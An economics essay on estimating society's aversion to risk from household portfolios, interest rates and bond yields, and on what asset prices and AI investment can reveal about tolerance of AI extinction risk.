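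*The Cross-Section of Household Preferences* (Calvet, Campbell, Gomes and Sodini, 2021) compares households using Swedish government records of what people own. It groups middle-aged shareholders by education, industry, age, wealth and the riskiness of their portfolios, then finds the preferences that best explain each group's saving and investment over time. The estimates of γ average 5.24, with a standard deviation of 0.47. If people differ this little, the rich can't be much less risk-averse than everyone else. However, the study covers only shareholders, and averaging over groups hides differences within them. It also estimates people's dislike of risk separately from their dislike of uneven consumption over time.

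The best evidence for the suspicion also comes from Sweden. In *Twin Picks* (2014), Calvet and Sodini compared the portfolios of twins, which removes many differences in genes and upbringing. The twin with more financial wealth tended to put a larger share of it into risky assets, with an elasticity of roughly 0.2. A twin with twice the wealth typically had a share about 15 percent larger, for example 46 percent instead of 40. The effect was weaker among richer people.

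Surveys include few of the very rich, who matter most for prices. In *Limited Risk Transfer Between Investors*, Gabaix, Koijen and colleagues (2025) studied clients of American wealth management firms that use the software platform Addepar. Their data include 439 portfolios that exceeded $1 billion at some point between 2016 and 2023. Among people who directly held more than $10 million of shares, median net worth was $66.7 million in these data and $34.8 million in the Federal Reserve's survey.

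In this sample, wealthier clients put more into private equity, hedge funds and similar assets, and less into both public shares and bonds. Clients at every level of wealth held about the same percentage in cash. Whether the richest clients seem less risk-averse therefore depends on how risky their private investments are, which is hard to measure because those assets seldom trade. Gabaix and colleagues point out that wealth doesn't explain most of the differences between portfolios.

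### Caution or circumstance?

A poorer person may hold few shares because of their situation rather than their preferences. Suppose two people each have γ = 4, savings of $50,000, and future wages worth $450,000 today. Shares have the same extra return and volatility as before (6.4 and 16 percent), so each person wants 62.5 percent of their total wealth, or $312,500, exposed to the stock market. The first has a very secure job and puts all $50,000 of their savings into shares, which is still far less than they want. The second works in a business whose fortunes follow the stock market, so three-quarters of the value of their wages behaves like shares. This person already bears $337,500 of stock market risk, more than they want, and buys no shares. An economist who looked only at their savings would infer a γ of at most 2.5 for the first person and an extremely high γ for the second.

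Entry costs have a similar effect. Under the same assumptions, owning the ideal amount of shares is worth 2 percent of a person's wealth each year after allowing for the risk. That is $10,000 for someone with $500,000 and no other resources, but only $100 for someone with $5,000. If opening an account and learning how to invest costs the equivalent of $200 a year, the poorer person will sensibly stay out.

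Lottery winners offer a direct test because chance decides who gets the money. *Windfall Gains and Stock Market Participation* (Briggs, Cesarini, Lindqvist and Östling, 2021) found that a $150,000 prize made Swedes who had owned no shares 12 percentage points more likely to buy some. The prize had no clear effect on whether existing shareholders stayed in the market. So lack of money does keep some people out. But most winners who had owned no shares still didn't buy any, and even entry costs of $31,000 couldn't explain why so few did. Pessimism about returns seems to be part of the explanation.

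Guiso and Paiella found that Italians who were more likely to face uncertain incomes or have trouble borrowing were also more risk-averse. Someone who could lose their job next month has good reason to refuse a gamble, and an economy-wide catastrophe might also cost them the job. But better insurance would probably make them less cautious, so their current caution is a poor guide to how they would weigh risks that affect everyone.

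### Do the bold become rich?

People who take more risk earn more on average because of the equity premium. *Heterogeneous Households under Uncertainty* (Veronesi 2019) shows how this can make wealth correlate with risk tolerance. In its model, as in the example population, people with a low γ borrow from the others to buy shares, so they get most of the gains in good times. A person's consumption is more volatile than the economy's by the same percentage that their risk tolerance exceeds the consumption-weighted average.

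Suppose 100 people start with equal consumption, are equally impatient, and can trade freely. Ten have γ = 2 and ninety have γ = 6. If the ninety more cautious people eventually triple their consumption, the other ten's consumption rises 27-fold (3³), because their risk tolerance is three times as high. Total consumption is then 5.4 times its original level, which would take about a century of growth at 1.7 percent a year. The ten now account for half of total consumption, and Γ has fallen from 5.0 to 3.0.

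Part of the link between wealth and low risk aversion comes from saving rather than risk-taking. In Veronesi's model, people with a low γ are also more willing to postpone consumption, so they save more when the economy is growing. Real fortunes also depend on inheritance, education, luck and the performance of particular companies. People who bet everything on a business and lost are not in the top 1 percent, so looking only at the rich overstates the rewards of taking risks.

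If less risk-averse people are more likely to become rich, the rich will have a lower γ on average even if getting richer doesn't change a person's γ. The panel studies and the suspicion that wealthier people are less risk-averse can then both be right. This would support the head-count version of the formula for 1/Γ, in which people keep their own γ. If wealth itself lowered γ, as the comparison of twins suggests, redistribution would change people's γs as well.

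### Do prices respond to who has the money?

Toda and Walsh (2020) looked for the effect in market returns. They prove in *The Equity Premium and the One Percent* that if wealth moves from people who hold relatively few stocks to people who hold more, the equity premium should fall. Since the rich hold more, stock returns should be lower after periods when the rich have become richer relative to everyone else. In American data, a rise in the top 1 percent's share of income preceded lower stock returns, relative to safe assets, over the following year. The result held when they controlled for standard predictors, such as the ratio of stock prices to dividends, and when they used changes in estate tax rates to isolate shifts in inequality that the stock market hadn't caused. They found a similar pattern in other countries, especially those more closed to foreign investors.

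This supports the idea that the distribution of money affects prices, but the effect looks too large for the theory to explain. An early version of Toda and Walsh's study estimated that a rise of one percentage point in the top income share lowered the next year's return by more than 5 percentage points. In the previous section's example, the rich own 70 percent of the wealth and have γ = 2, while everyone else has γ = 6. Moving one percent of total wealth to the rich lowers Γ from 2.50 to 2.48 and the equity premium from 6.40 to 6.35 percent, about a hundredth of the estimated change. The example uses shares of wealth rather than income, but this can hardly account for the whole difference. Something else, such as waves of optimism that enrich shareholders and then fade, probably explains much of the pattern. Toda and Walsh's theorem also applies if the rich hold more shares because they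 are more optimistic, so their evidence can't show that the rich are less risk-averse.

Gabaix and colleagues tested another prediction. In models where people differ in γ, a rise in share prices makes less risk-averse investors relatively richer, and they then buy more shares from more risk-averse ones. This trading makes the equity premium fall further. They call it risk transfer and measure it as the percentage by which a group changes its exposure to the stock market through buying and selling. A model with one representative investor has no risk transfer, because there is nobody to trade with.

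Gabaix and colleagues divided investors into two groups by how exposed their liquid assets were to the stock market. The average exposure was 43 percent in the cautious group and 81 percent in the bold group. In a typical quarter, the cautious group changed its exposure by 1.0 percent and the bold group by 0.31 percent, an average of about 0.65 percent. At that rate, someone with an exposure of 50 percent would move to 50.3 percent. When Gabaix and colleagues simulated Gârleanu and Panageas's model, the changes were 78 percent for the cautious group and 3.5 percent for the bold group.

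The simple portfolio rule does no better. Suppose share prices fall by 10 percent for reasons unrelated to these investors, which raises their expected extra return from 4 to 5 percent a year. An investor who follows the rule will want 25 percent more shares because of the higher return, plus another 2 percent to restore the old balance of their portfolio. The rule therefore predicts a 27 percent change in shares held, but in the data, a 10 percent price movement goes with a change of about 0.9 percent.

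Gabaix and colleagues can reproduce the data by assuming that investors react weakly to changes in expected returns and adjust their portfolios slowly. This weakens the case for inferring Γ from prices. When investors barely respond, prices may have to move a long way before anyone will buy, and an economist who ignored this would mistake the weak response for a change in risk aversion. Slow trading doesn't prove that people have the same γ, though, since the gap between exposures of 43 and 81 percent is large. The more exposed group also loses more in a crash even if nobody trades. The sample covers only seven years, and it excludes portfolios below $100,000, so it provides no evidence about people who own little or no stock.

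### How large could the gap be?

The covariance condition turns this evidence into a range for Γ. The covariance is the correlation between wealth and risk tolerance multiplied by both standard deviations. Suppose the top 1 percent of people own 32.5 percent of wealth, the bottom half own 2.3 percent, and everyone else owns the remaining 65.2 percent. If people within each group are equally wealthy, the standard deviation of wealth is 3.2 times the average.

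Suppose also that the average risk tolerance is 0.2, which makes the head-count figure for risk aversion 5.0. The table shows Γ for two spreads of risk tolerance. In the narrow one, the standard deviation is 9 percent of the average, as in the Swedish estimates of γ. In the wide one, it is 75 percent, to allow for the large differences between people found in surveys.

| Correlation between wealth and risk tolerance | Γ with a narrow spread | Γ with a wide spread |
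|---|---|---|
| −0.05 | 5.1 | 5.7 |
| 0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 0.1 | 4.9 | 4.0 |
| 0.3 | 4.6 | 2.9 |

With a correlation of 0.1 and a wide spread, for example, the covariance is 0.1 × 3.2 × 0.15 = 0.048, so 1/Γ is 0.248 and Γ is 4.0. A correlation of 0.1 means wealth accounts for only 1 percent of the variation in risk tolerance, a link that would be easy to miss in a survey. It still lowers Γ by a fifth because so few people hold so much of the wealth. If the effect came entirely from a difference in risk tolerance between the top 1 percent and everyone else, the top 1 percent would need an average tolerance equivalent to a γ of 2.8, or 1.5 for a correlation of 0.3.

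The twins' elasticity of 0.2 gives a gap near the bottom of the table. Applied to the three wealth groups, it implies a γ of about 2.0 for the top 1 percent, 3.8 for the middle group and 7.5 for the bottom half, and a Γ of 3.0. This probably overstates the gap, because it applies an average for Swedish twins to groups whose wealth differs 700-fold, and wealth had a weaker effect among richer twins. Guiso and Paiella's elasticity implies instead that γ rises with wealth. If groups are weighted by their share of consumption, and the richest tenth account for a quarter of it, Γ is about 5.2.

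A modest positive correlation between wealth and risk tolerance fits the evidence best, which would put Γ between 4 and 5 when the head-count figure is 5. The estimate depends on how one measures wealth. Treating everyone in the top 1 percent as equally rich understates billionaires' wealth, and correcting this would widen the gap between Γ and the head-count figure for any given correlation. Counting future wages as wealth would narrow the gap. If that halved the standard deviation of wealth, a correlation of 0.1 with a wide spread in risk tolerance would give a Γ of 4.5 instead of 4.0.

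## What can asset prices say about a risk that would kill the investors?

The estimates of Γ in the previous section come from risks that people expect to live through, such as recessions and stock market crashes. A financial asset is a promise of money later, and extinction would leave nobody to pay that money or spend it. Investors who fear extinction may still save less, so prices can partly reflect how likely they think it is. But prices can't show how much extinction risk those investors would accept in return for faster growth.

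### Why nobody can insure against extinction

However frightened people are, they would pay nothing for an insurance policy that pays its holder $1 million if AI kills everyone. This is because the stochastic discount factor M is zero after extinction, as explained in the first section.

This breaks one of the usual rules of finance. Andrews and Farboodi explain that economists normally assume M is above zero in every possible future. If M were zero in one of them, investors could get a payment in that future for free, and they would normally rush to take it. They have no reason to do so when the payment arrives after the end of humanity.

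The closest thing to insurance against extinction is to spend more now, which brings some pleasures forward but doesn't compensate anyone for losing their life. How much people spend now affects the interest rate, and this is the main way fear of extinction can affect asset prices.

### How a fear of extinction enters the interest rate

Suppose someone saves one more dollar for a year at a real interest rate of r. They lose the marginal utility of a dollar today, u′(c₀). Next year they receive 1 + r dollars, each worth u′(c₁) to them, but only if they are alive. If ρ is their impatience and δ is the chance of extinction during the year, they will keep saving until the cost equals the expected benefit:

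u′(c₀) = (1 − ρ) × (1 − δ) × (1 + r) × u′(c₁).

With constant relative risk aversion, consumption growth of g multiplies marginal utility by (1 + g)^(−γ). Putting this into the equation and solving for the interest rate gives

1 + r = (1 + g)^γ / [(1 − ρ)(1 − δ)],

which, when all the rates are small, is roughly

r = ρ + δ + γg.

This is the rule from the first section with a term added for extinction. If ρ is 1 percent, γ is 2 and expected growth is 1 percent, the interest rate is 3 percent. A 1 percent yearly chance of extinction raises it to 4 percent, because people who may not be alive next year need a higher return to be willing to save.

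In this rule, γ multiplies growth but not δ. The chance of extinction adds to δ, like extra impatience, because people may not be alive to enjoy the money. For a given growth rate, a 1 percent yearly chance of extinction therefore adds one percentage point to the interest rate whether γ is 1 or 10.

The rule also leaves out how good it is to be alive. Suppose two people both have γ = 2 and consume one unit a year, but the second enjoys life much more. Their utility is u(c) = b − 1/c, with b = 2 for the first and b = 7 for the second. Marginal utility is 1/c² for both because it doesn't depend on b, so they save the same amount and buy the same shares and bonds.

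Suppose each of them is offered double their consumption for life in return for a single, immediate risk of death. The first person's utility would rise from 1 to 1.5, so they would accept a risk of up to 33 percent. The second person's would rise from 6 to 6.5, so they would accept only about 8 percent. An economist could not work out which person was which from any record of their trades, because asset prices depend on the value of an extra dollar while alive, while the risk a person will accept also depends on how much better it is to be alive than dead.

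### Whose fears count?

The interest rate doesn't weight everyone's beliefs equally either. Suppose the interest rate is 2 percent, and someone with γ = 2 and impatience of 1 percent plans for their consumption to grow by 0.5 percent a year. If they come to believe that extinction has a 5 percent chance each year, under the rule they will plan for their consumption to fall by 2 percent a year instead. They will spend more now and leave less for later.

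If everyone has the same γ and impatience, adding up these plans shows that the δ in the interest rate is an average of people's beliefs, weighted by their shares of consumption. If people who account for 1 percent of consumption adopt the 5 percent estimate and nobody else changes their estimate, the interest rate rises by only 0.05 percentage points.

A forum essay, *No, the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI timelines*, argues that traders who expect AGI soon have little incentive to correct prices. (The EMH, or efficient-market hypothesis, is the idea that prices already reflect what investors know.) Usually a few well-informed traders can correct a price by betting against it. But a bet on extinction or unlimited wealth only ties up a trader's money until it is useless, so a trader who expects either would do better to spend more. The essay estimates that tens of millions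 of people would have to spend more before interest rates moved. A trader could still profit if other investors became frightened while money was still useful, but that means betting on other people's opinions, and the trader could easily get the timing wrong.

### Disasters with survivors

Prices are much more informative about a disaster that some people survive. Andrews and Farboodi note that in Robert Barro's 2006 rare-disaster model, an asset can still pay out when total consumption is low, so the fear of disaster raises the value of safe assets and lowers the interest rate.

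Suppose the safe interest rate would be 2 percent without any risk of disaster. The table shows how that rate changes when people learn of a 1 percent yearly chance of either extinction or a disaster that halves everyone's consumption.

| γ | Safe interest rate with a risk of halved consumption | Safe interest rate with a risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 3.0% |
| 2 | −1.0% | 3.0% |
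| 4 | −11.3% | 3.0% |

In the middle column, a dollar after the disaster is worth 2, 4 or 16 times as much as it would be without the disaster, depending on γ, so an economist who knew the probability of the disaster could work out γ from the interest rate. In the last column, the interest rate is the same for every value of γ.

The two risks can also offset each other's effect on the interest rate. With γ = 2, a 1 percent chance of halved consumption and a 3 percent chance of extinction would leave the rate at exactly 2 percent. Someone watching the bond market could not tell that investors saw a 4 percent chance of calamity each year.

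Economists usually infer Γ from the equity premium, but this doesn't work for extinction. A 1 percent chance of extinction next year lowers the prices of bond payments and dividends due after it by the same 1 percent, so the reductions cancel when an economist compares the returns that survivors earn on shares and bonds. An estimate such as Pindyck and Wang's, which relies on catastrophes with survivors, therefore doesn't extend to extinction. If an AI catastrophe would leave many people alive and markets working, share and bond prices could reveal how averse investors are to it, subject to the problems of wealth weighting and incomplete markets.

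### What low interest rates can rule out

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish used the interest-rate rule to ask whether markets expected AI to transform the world. They pointed out in January 2023 that the real interest rate on 30-year American government bonds was 1.6 percent at the end of 2022 and had been below zero as recently as that March. In autumn 2021 the British government had sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond with a real rate of −2.4 percent. They concluded that investors didn't think either explosive growth or extinction was likely in the coming decades.

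A 1.6 percent rate can be consistent with a substantial risk of extinction. If impatience and growth contributed nothing to the rate, the rule would allow a 1.6 percent chance of extinction every year, or 38 percent over 30 years. If ordinary growth accounted for one percentage point, the remaining 0.6 percent would imply a chance of about 17 percent over the same 30 years. A low long-term rate is better evidence against a large near-term risk than against a smaller one that lasts for decades.

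Uncertainty about growth also lowers interest rates, because people save as a precaution. In the version that Chow and colleagues give, the rule subtracts a further ½γ² times the variance of consumption growth. With γ = 2, a standard deviation of 2 percent lowers the rate by less than a tenth of a percentage point, but a standard deviation of 10 percent lowers it by two points. AI that might make people either much richer or much poorer could therefore leave the interest rate unchanged.

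The argument depends on growth expectations raising real interest rates, which some earlier studies had cast doubt on. Many of those studies calculated real rates from ordinary bonds, using past inflation to estimate expected inflation. Chow and colleagues instead used inflation-linked bonds and professional forecasters' predictions for 89 countries. They found that real rates were higher when forecasters expected more growth over the next ten years, and that high rates tended to come before high growth. They also found that rates rose after surprises about new patents, which are less likely to be caused by interest rates. According to Andrews and Farboodi, the June 2026 version of the study still finds the link between expected growth and real rates across countries.

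None of this evidence comes from economies growing 30 percent a year. A boom that enriches everyone won't make people less eager to save if they care mainly about how their consumption compares with their neighbours', or if new products keep an extra dollar as valuable as ever. Chow and colleagues show that in both cases the prospect of extinction would still raise interest rates, but the prospect of a boom might not.

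Interest rates do not yet reflect the growth that many people in the AI industry expect. Basil Halperin, who co-wrote the study, was still discussing why in an interview recorded in March 2026, the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026).

### Doom and bliss look the same

An extremely good outcome has the same effect on the discount factor as extinction. If AI made everything so plentiful that people could consume as much as they liked, an extra dollar would be worth nothing to them and M would again be zero. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Pricing Transformative AI*, call the two possibilities "doom" and "bliss". In their model, assets stop affecting anyone's well-being after an unknown date T. The discount factor has its usual value before T and is zero afterwards. Prices are the same whether T is the date when everybody dies or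 the date when scarcity ends.

So δ in the interest-rate rule is the combined chance of doom and bliss. A δ of 2 percent could come from investors who are sure AI will eventually kill everyone, from investors who are sure it will bring paradise, or from any mixture of the two. Economists who want to know how much risk of doom people would accept for a chance of bliss can't even observe the odds investors have in mind.

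### Bond yields after new AI models

Andrews and Farboodi used this framework to study how bond markets react to AI news. They chose bonds because a government bond's payments don't depend on AI companies' profits, so a change in its price is more likely to reflect a change in M. Share indexes also leave out private companies, as Chow and colleagues noted. When they wrote, OpenAI's success would not have appeared in any index.

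The 2025 draft covered releases by five AI companies in 2023 and 2024 and found that yields fell by more than 0.12 percentage points on average. The July 2026 version covers 30 release dates for models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Yields on American government bonds began to fall 10 to 15 trading days before a typical release and stayed lower for about six weeks after it. They may have fallen early because of leaks, since outside experts had access to some of the models before the public did. The simple rule predicts that yields would instead rise if a new model made investors expect faster growth or a greater danger of extinction.

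Many other things move bond yields, so Andrews and Farboodi compared the release dates with placebo dates. They drew 5,000 sets of random trading days, each with as many days per year as there were real releases, and measured how yields changed around them. After adjusting for the number of different bonds tested, the result was significant at the 5 percent level in a window of 15 trading days either side of a release (p = 0.039), but not with 30 days either side (p = 0.132). A second test kept the release dates fixed and shifted the yields forwards or backwards in time. This test does not require companies to release models at random, but it could use fewer releases, and its results were weaker (p = 0.080 and 0.150).

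They then separated good news about AI progress from bad, using forecasts on Metaculus, a forecasting website, of when the first general AI system will arrive. The median forecast moved closer around the time of 17 releases and further away around the time of 13. Yields fell significantly around the first group in both windows when compared with placebo dates (p = 0.007 and 0.040), but did not change significantly around the second. In the shorter window, the more a release brought the forecast forward, the more long-term yields tended to fall.

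Oddly, yields didn't rise around the 13 disappointing releases. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that these releases were disappointing by only one measure. On another Metaculus question, the forecast probability that AI will reach human-level intelligence before 2040 rose by an average of 0.5 percentage points around these releases and 1.3 points around the faster group. Investors may have seen both groups as good news for AI, but the faster group as better news.

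The pattern is fairly robust for such a small sample. It doesn't depend on any single release, and at long maturities it holds when the placebo dates are Federal Reserve meetings, inflation reports or technology conferences. But removing certain combinations of two or three releases makes it statistically insignificant. Sixteen of the 30 dates fell in 2025, so many of the windows overlap and the releases are not 30 independent tests.

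### From yields to beliefs

Andrews and Farboodi assume complete markets and a representative agent to infer a change in beliefs from the fall in yields. They look at the interest rates that bond prices imply for more than ten years ahead, when they assume AI will have begun to affect long-run growth. Greater uncertainty about that growth would lower the implied rates more at longer horizons. They find no clear sign of this, only a general fall of about 0.098 percentage points per release.

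In the rule r = ρ + δ + γg, a fall of this size could come from δ, the yearly chance of doom or bliss, or from g, expected growth. The fall in δ would be the full 0.098 points whatever γ is, while the fall in g would be 0.098/γ, or 0.049 points with γ = 2. This is why the first section gives two figures.

Over all 30 releases, the changes add up to 2.93 percentage points in the yearly chance of an extreme outcome or 1.47 points in annual growth. Both are hard to believe. The yearly chance of doom or bliss could fall by 2.93 points only if it started at least that high, which would mean a chance of about 59 percent over 30 years. It would also be strange for investors to think bliss less likely each time AI progress beat expectations. They could have become less worried about doom, but we can't confirm this from ordinary bond prices.

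Comparing ordinary American government bonds with those whose payments rise with inflation gives a partial answer. Neither kind is worth anything after doom or bliss, so a change in δ should change both prices by the same proportion and leave their ratio unchanged. Andrews and Farboodi found that the ratio rose around model releases for bonds with maturities of about nine years or more. At least some of the fall in yields must therefore have other causes, perhaps including lower expected inflation, though the test doesn't rule out a change in δ as well.

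Yields may also have fallen because government debt became safer. Howard Kung and colleagues argue that faster growth would improve the American government's finances and make it less likely to default, so investors would accept a lower yield. If this were the main reason, the price of insurance against an American default should also have fallen around the releases. Andrews and Farboodi found no strong pattern of this kind.

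### When bond buyers miss the boom

All these calculations treat the market as one investor whose consumption is everyone's total consumption. But if the people who buy bonds expect to miss out on the growth from AI, good news about AI can lower interest rates without making anyone less optimistic about total growth.

Suppose workers account for 60 percent of consumption and expect theirs to fall by 2 percent a year as AI takes over their jobs. The owners of AI companies account for the other 40 percent and expect theirs to grow by 30.5 percent a year. Total consumption will grow by 11 percent. With impatience of 1 percent and γ = 2, the rule for a single representative agent gives an interest rate of 23 percent. But the workers want to save so much that they would hold bonds at −3 percent, while the owners would borrow at any rate below 62 percent. If the owners can't borrow against their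 future wealth, the workers set the price of bonds and the interest rate is −3 percent.

Broadly, Caleb Maresca's model, which Marginal Revolution describes, has AI moving wealth towards people who hold risky assets, while buyers of safe bonds share little of the gain. The safe interest rate falls to near zero, as the first section explained, and the equity premium grows from 6 percent to more than 20 percent. Bond yields fall slightly at every maturity, even if companies adopt AI very quickly.

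In this model, the equity premium is a badly misleading measure of society's tolerance of risk. With stock market volatility of 16 percent, the simple portfolio rule, Γ = (μ − r)/σ², gives a Γ of about 2.3 for a premium of 6 percent and about 7.8 for a premium of 20 percent. An economist who applied the rule would conclude that investors had become three times as cautious, when only their circumstances had changed.

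Some models of this kind predict high interest rates. According to Blockworks, Maresca's earlier work on AI forecast a rate of up to 16 percent. In that model, people compete to build up wealth before AI arrives because their wealth will determine how much AI labour they control. Maresca says the two papers "bracket the range of theoretical possibilities". If reasonable assumptions can produce either zero or 16 percent, a bond yield is weak evidence of what investors believe unless we already know who gains from AI and who can borrow.

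Caballero (2025), in *Speculative-Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, reaches low interest rates by a different route. In this model workers own nothing and spend all their wages, while capitalists own everything and save a larger part of their income as they get richer. AI does work that people used to do, so income moves from workers to capitalists. The extra saving eventually pushes down the return that capitalists require, which is

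R = ρ / (1 + θW)

in the long run, where W is their wealth and θ measures how much they value wealth for its own sake. If ρ is 5 percent and θW rises from 0.25 to 1, the return falls from 4 to 2.5 percent.

Low required returns make AI companies more valuable, and high valuations encourage the investment that makes capitalists richer. The boom can therefore justify itself, but it can also collapse if investors lose confidence. Caballero calls this a possibility argument and doesn't claim that current share prices are rational.

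This could explain why good news for AI lowers long-term yields even if most people expect to consume more. The timing fits less well. In Caballero's model, interest rates stay fairly high early in the boom and fall sharply only later, but Andrews and Farboodi found that when a release moved the Metaculus forecast earlier, yields on inflation-linked bonds fell most at short maturities.

Caballero's model has no explicit risk. AI companies become expensive and safe returns fall because rich people save a lot, so neither change is a sign that anyone has accepted a gamble.

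### Buying AI shares out of fear

Expensive AI shares can even be a sign that investors fear AI. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen 2026) studies a typical household that might lose much of its income to AI and buys AI shares as partial insurance. The paper is also an experiment in which Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, wrote the preface and a page-and-a-half outline, and AI agents produced nearly all of the rest. Chen chose the best of five drafts and corrected a few errors by hand.

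The model includes a small chance each year of a "singularity", a sudden leap in what AI can do. If one happens, total consumption rises by 50 percent, but the household's share halves, so its own consumption falls by 25 percent. With γ = 4, a dollar is then worth about 3.2 times as much to the household as before. Dividends from AI shares more than triple at that point, while dividends from other shares rise by only 20 percent, so the household will pay a high price for AI shares. It can't fully insure itself, because the people who gain most hold stakes in private companies that it can't buy, or in companies that don't exist yet.

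Some singularities kill everyone. The table gives the ratio of share prices to yearly dividends when the chance of a singularity is 1 percent a year.

| Chance that a singularity causes extinction | AI shares | Other shares | AI shares relative to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 26.5 | 13.3 | 2.0 |
| 5% | 24.8 | 12.9 | 1.9 |
| 10% | 23.2 | 12.6 | 1.8 |
| 20% | 20.5 | 12.0 | 1.7 |

The risk of extinction lowers the price of AI shares because the household is less likely to be alive to collect on the insurance they provide. In this model, that risk alone lowers the ratio from 26.5 to 20.5. Someone who saw only the fall might think that investors had become more frightened of losing their jobs to AI or less excited about its profits, though neither has changed.

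In this market, total consumption rises by 50 percent in a singularity that people survive. A representative agent with γ = 4 who consumed that total would value a dollar afterwards at only a fifth of its value today. The household values it 16 times as highly as that agent would, or at about three times its value today. An economist who used total consumption would probably conclude that people buy AI shares to bet on a boom, but the household buys them to protect itself against losing out in that boom.

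It is unclear how much of the real price of AI shares comes from this motive. Chen points out that the technology-heavy Nasdaq index has risen about 50 percent more than the S&P 500 since 2015, but part of the difference comes from faster earnings growth, and both indexes contain many AI companies. The effect in the model also depends on the singularity being fairly likely. At a yearly chance of 0.1 percent, AI shares are only about 6 percent more expensive than others relative to their dividends.

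Government policy could change the price of AI shares without changing anyone's attitude to risk. If the household expected the state to tax the winners and share the proceeds, it would need less insurance and would pay less for the shares. In the paper's example of a much larger singularity, total consumption rises tenfold but the household's share falls to a twentieth of what it was, so its consumption halves. A 30 percent tax on the AI owners' consumption would leave the household with 3.5 times its original consumption, even if more than a quarter of the revenue was wasted.

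### Would the household stop AI?

Chen also asks whether the household would block AI development if it could. The singularity can now be good or bad for the household. In the paper's example, a singularity has a 70 percent chance of being good and a 30 percent chance of being bad. A good one raises the household's consumption to about 2.1 times its old level, and a bad one again reduces it by 25 percent. Stopping AI would permanently reduce the household's consumption by 1 percent.

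With γ = 10, the household stops AI development. Leaving extinction aside, it considers the singularity as bad as losing 14 percent of its consumption for certain. If it could trade stakes in every AI company, it would gain 50 percent whether the singularity was good or bad, and would let development go ahead. Calls to halt AI may therefore partly reflect the lack of insurance against losing out.

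The result depends heavily on γ. At γ = 4, the value the paper uses for its share prices, the same singularity would be equivalent to a guaranteed gain of 8.5 percent, and the household would have no reason to stop it. The veto and the table of share prices therefore describe households with very different attitudes to risk.

Chen warns in the preface that the general proposition about the veto is wrong as written and holds only without the risk of extinction. The mistake was in the outline, and the AI agents meant to check the paper missed it. The numerical example still works without extinction, because the household's fear of losing income is enough to make it stop AI.

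When γ is above 1, the paper's formula gives every level of consumption a negative utility, but the paper sets the utility of extinction at zero. Taken literally, this means the household would rather be dead than have any amount of money. If the paper instead treated extinction as living with zero consumption, its utility would be minus infinity, and the household would stop AI at almost any cost, even with perfect insurance against losing income. The share prices in the table are the same under both assumptions because they depend only on what a dollar is worth to people who are alive.

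## Does investing in AI reveal a willingness to accept catastrophe?

Most people who buy shares are betting on what AI will do, but people who pay to build it affect the outcome. Investment might therefore seem a better guide than prices to how much danger people will accept. Investors bought shares in Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, when it first sold them to the public, despite the warnings in its prospectus. In that document, published in October 2026, the company warned that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from an AI catastrophe, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. The list of risks filled 93 of the 335 pages, according to Ortutay (2026) in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*.

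### Where the money comes from

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta are the biggest spenders. Fitzgerald (2026) calculates in *Follow the CAPEX* that the four spent more than $210 billion on buildings and equipment in the third quarter of 2026, up 84 percent from a year earlier. They expect to spend $720 to $740 billion over the whole year, though some of that pays for warehouses and ordinary cloud computing. EconoTimes' *Big Tech Earnings Put AI Returns in Focus Ahead of Fed Decision* (2026) cites a higher estimate of nearly $800 billion, which includes finance leases and customers' prepayments.

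These companies pay for much of this with profits from their existing businesses, such as advertising and online shopping, and raise some of the rest by selling bonds. Neither source requires anyone outside the company to think about catastrophe. People who click on an advertisement don't know they are funding a data centre, and bondholders receive the same interest however well AI does, so they mainly care whether the company can repay them.

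AI laboratories rely more on outside investors. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic had raised $141 billion before its public offering, still had $131 billion of it, and had committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, count $417 billion in future leases of computers and infrastructure.

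In November 2026 Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83 each. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company expects to keep about $117 billion from this offering and a simultaneous private sale. Google bought about $10 billion of shares, which reduced the financing Anthropic could still request from it by the same amount. Broadcom bought about $1 billion. Broadcom supplies Anthropic with computing equipment and has offered financing to help pay for that equipment, so it had a reason to support a large customer whatever it thought about catastrophe.

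As Zinner points out, Anthropic receives no money when investors trade its shares with each other. Most people who buy AI shares therefore don't directly fund AI development. Their demand can raise the share price, which makes it cheaper for the company to raise money later, but a single purchase has a tiny effect.

### Who makes the decisions

Anthropic's voting rules separate control from ownership almost completely. The table shows the main share classes, as Lichtenberg (2026) describes them in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

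| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and the founders | 49.9% in total | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% on most matters | No |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Almost none | Yes |

Anthropic told investors that holders of Class A shares "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote. The founders decide how to vote the Class F share, and if most of them can't agree, its votes follow those of the public. Each founder owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth about $20 billion at the offer price. Each has pledged to give away 80 percent of their stake but would keep their votes after doing so. Mowshowitz adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

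Some other founders, including Mark Zuckerberg at Meta, have similar control of their companies. According to Lichtenberg, 41 percent of companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares, compared with about 10 percent over the previous 45 years.

Many people whose money is invested in AI never decided to invest in it. Someone whose pension tracks a stock market index owns a little of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta, and a fund manager usually casts the shareholder votes. Venture capital managers choose to invest in AI companies, but mostly with other people's money. They typically keep about a fifth of the profits and don't have to repay losses, which would encourage even a cautious manager to gamble.

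The formula for Γ doesn't describe decisions about how much to spend on AI, because a few founders, executives and fund managers make those decisions. Their choices could be much bolder or more cautious than the average shareholder would like.

### Investors bear little of the danger they create

Suppose $1 trillion of spending on AI, somewhat more than the four big companies plan for 2026, adds one percentage point to the chance of human extinction, and every dollar adds the same amount of risk. Someone who invests $1 million then adds

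1% × ($1 million / $1 trillion) = 1 in 100 million.

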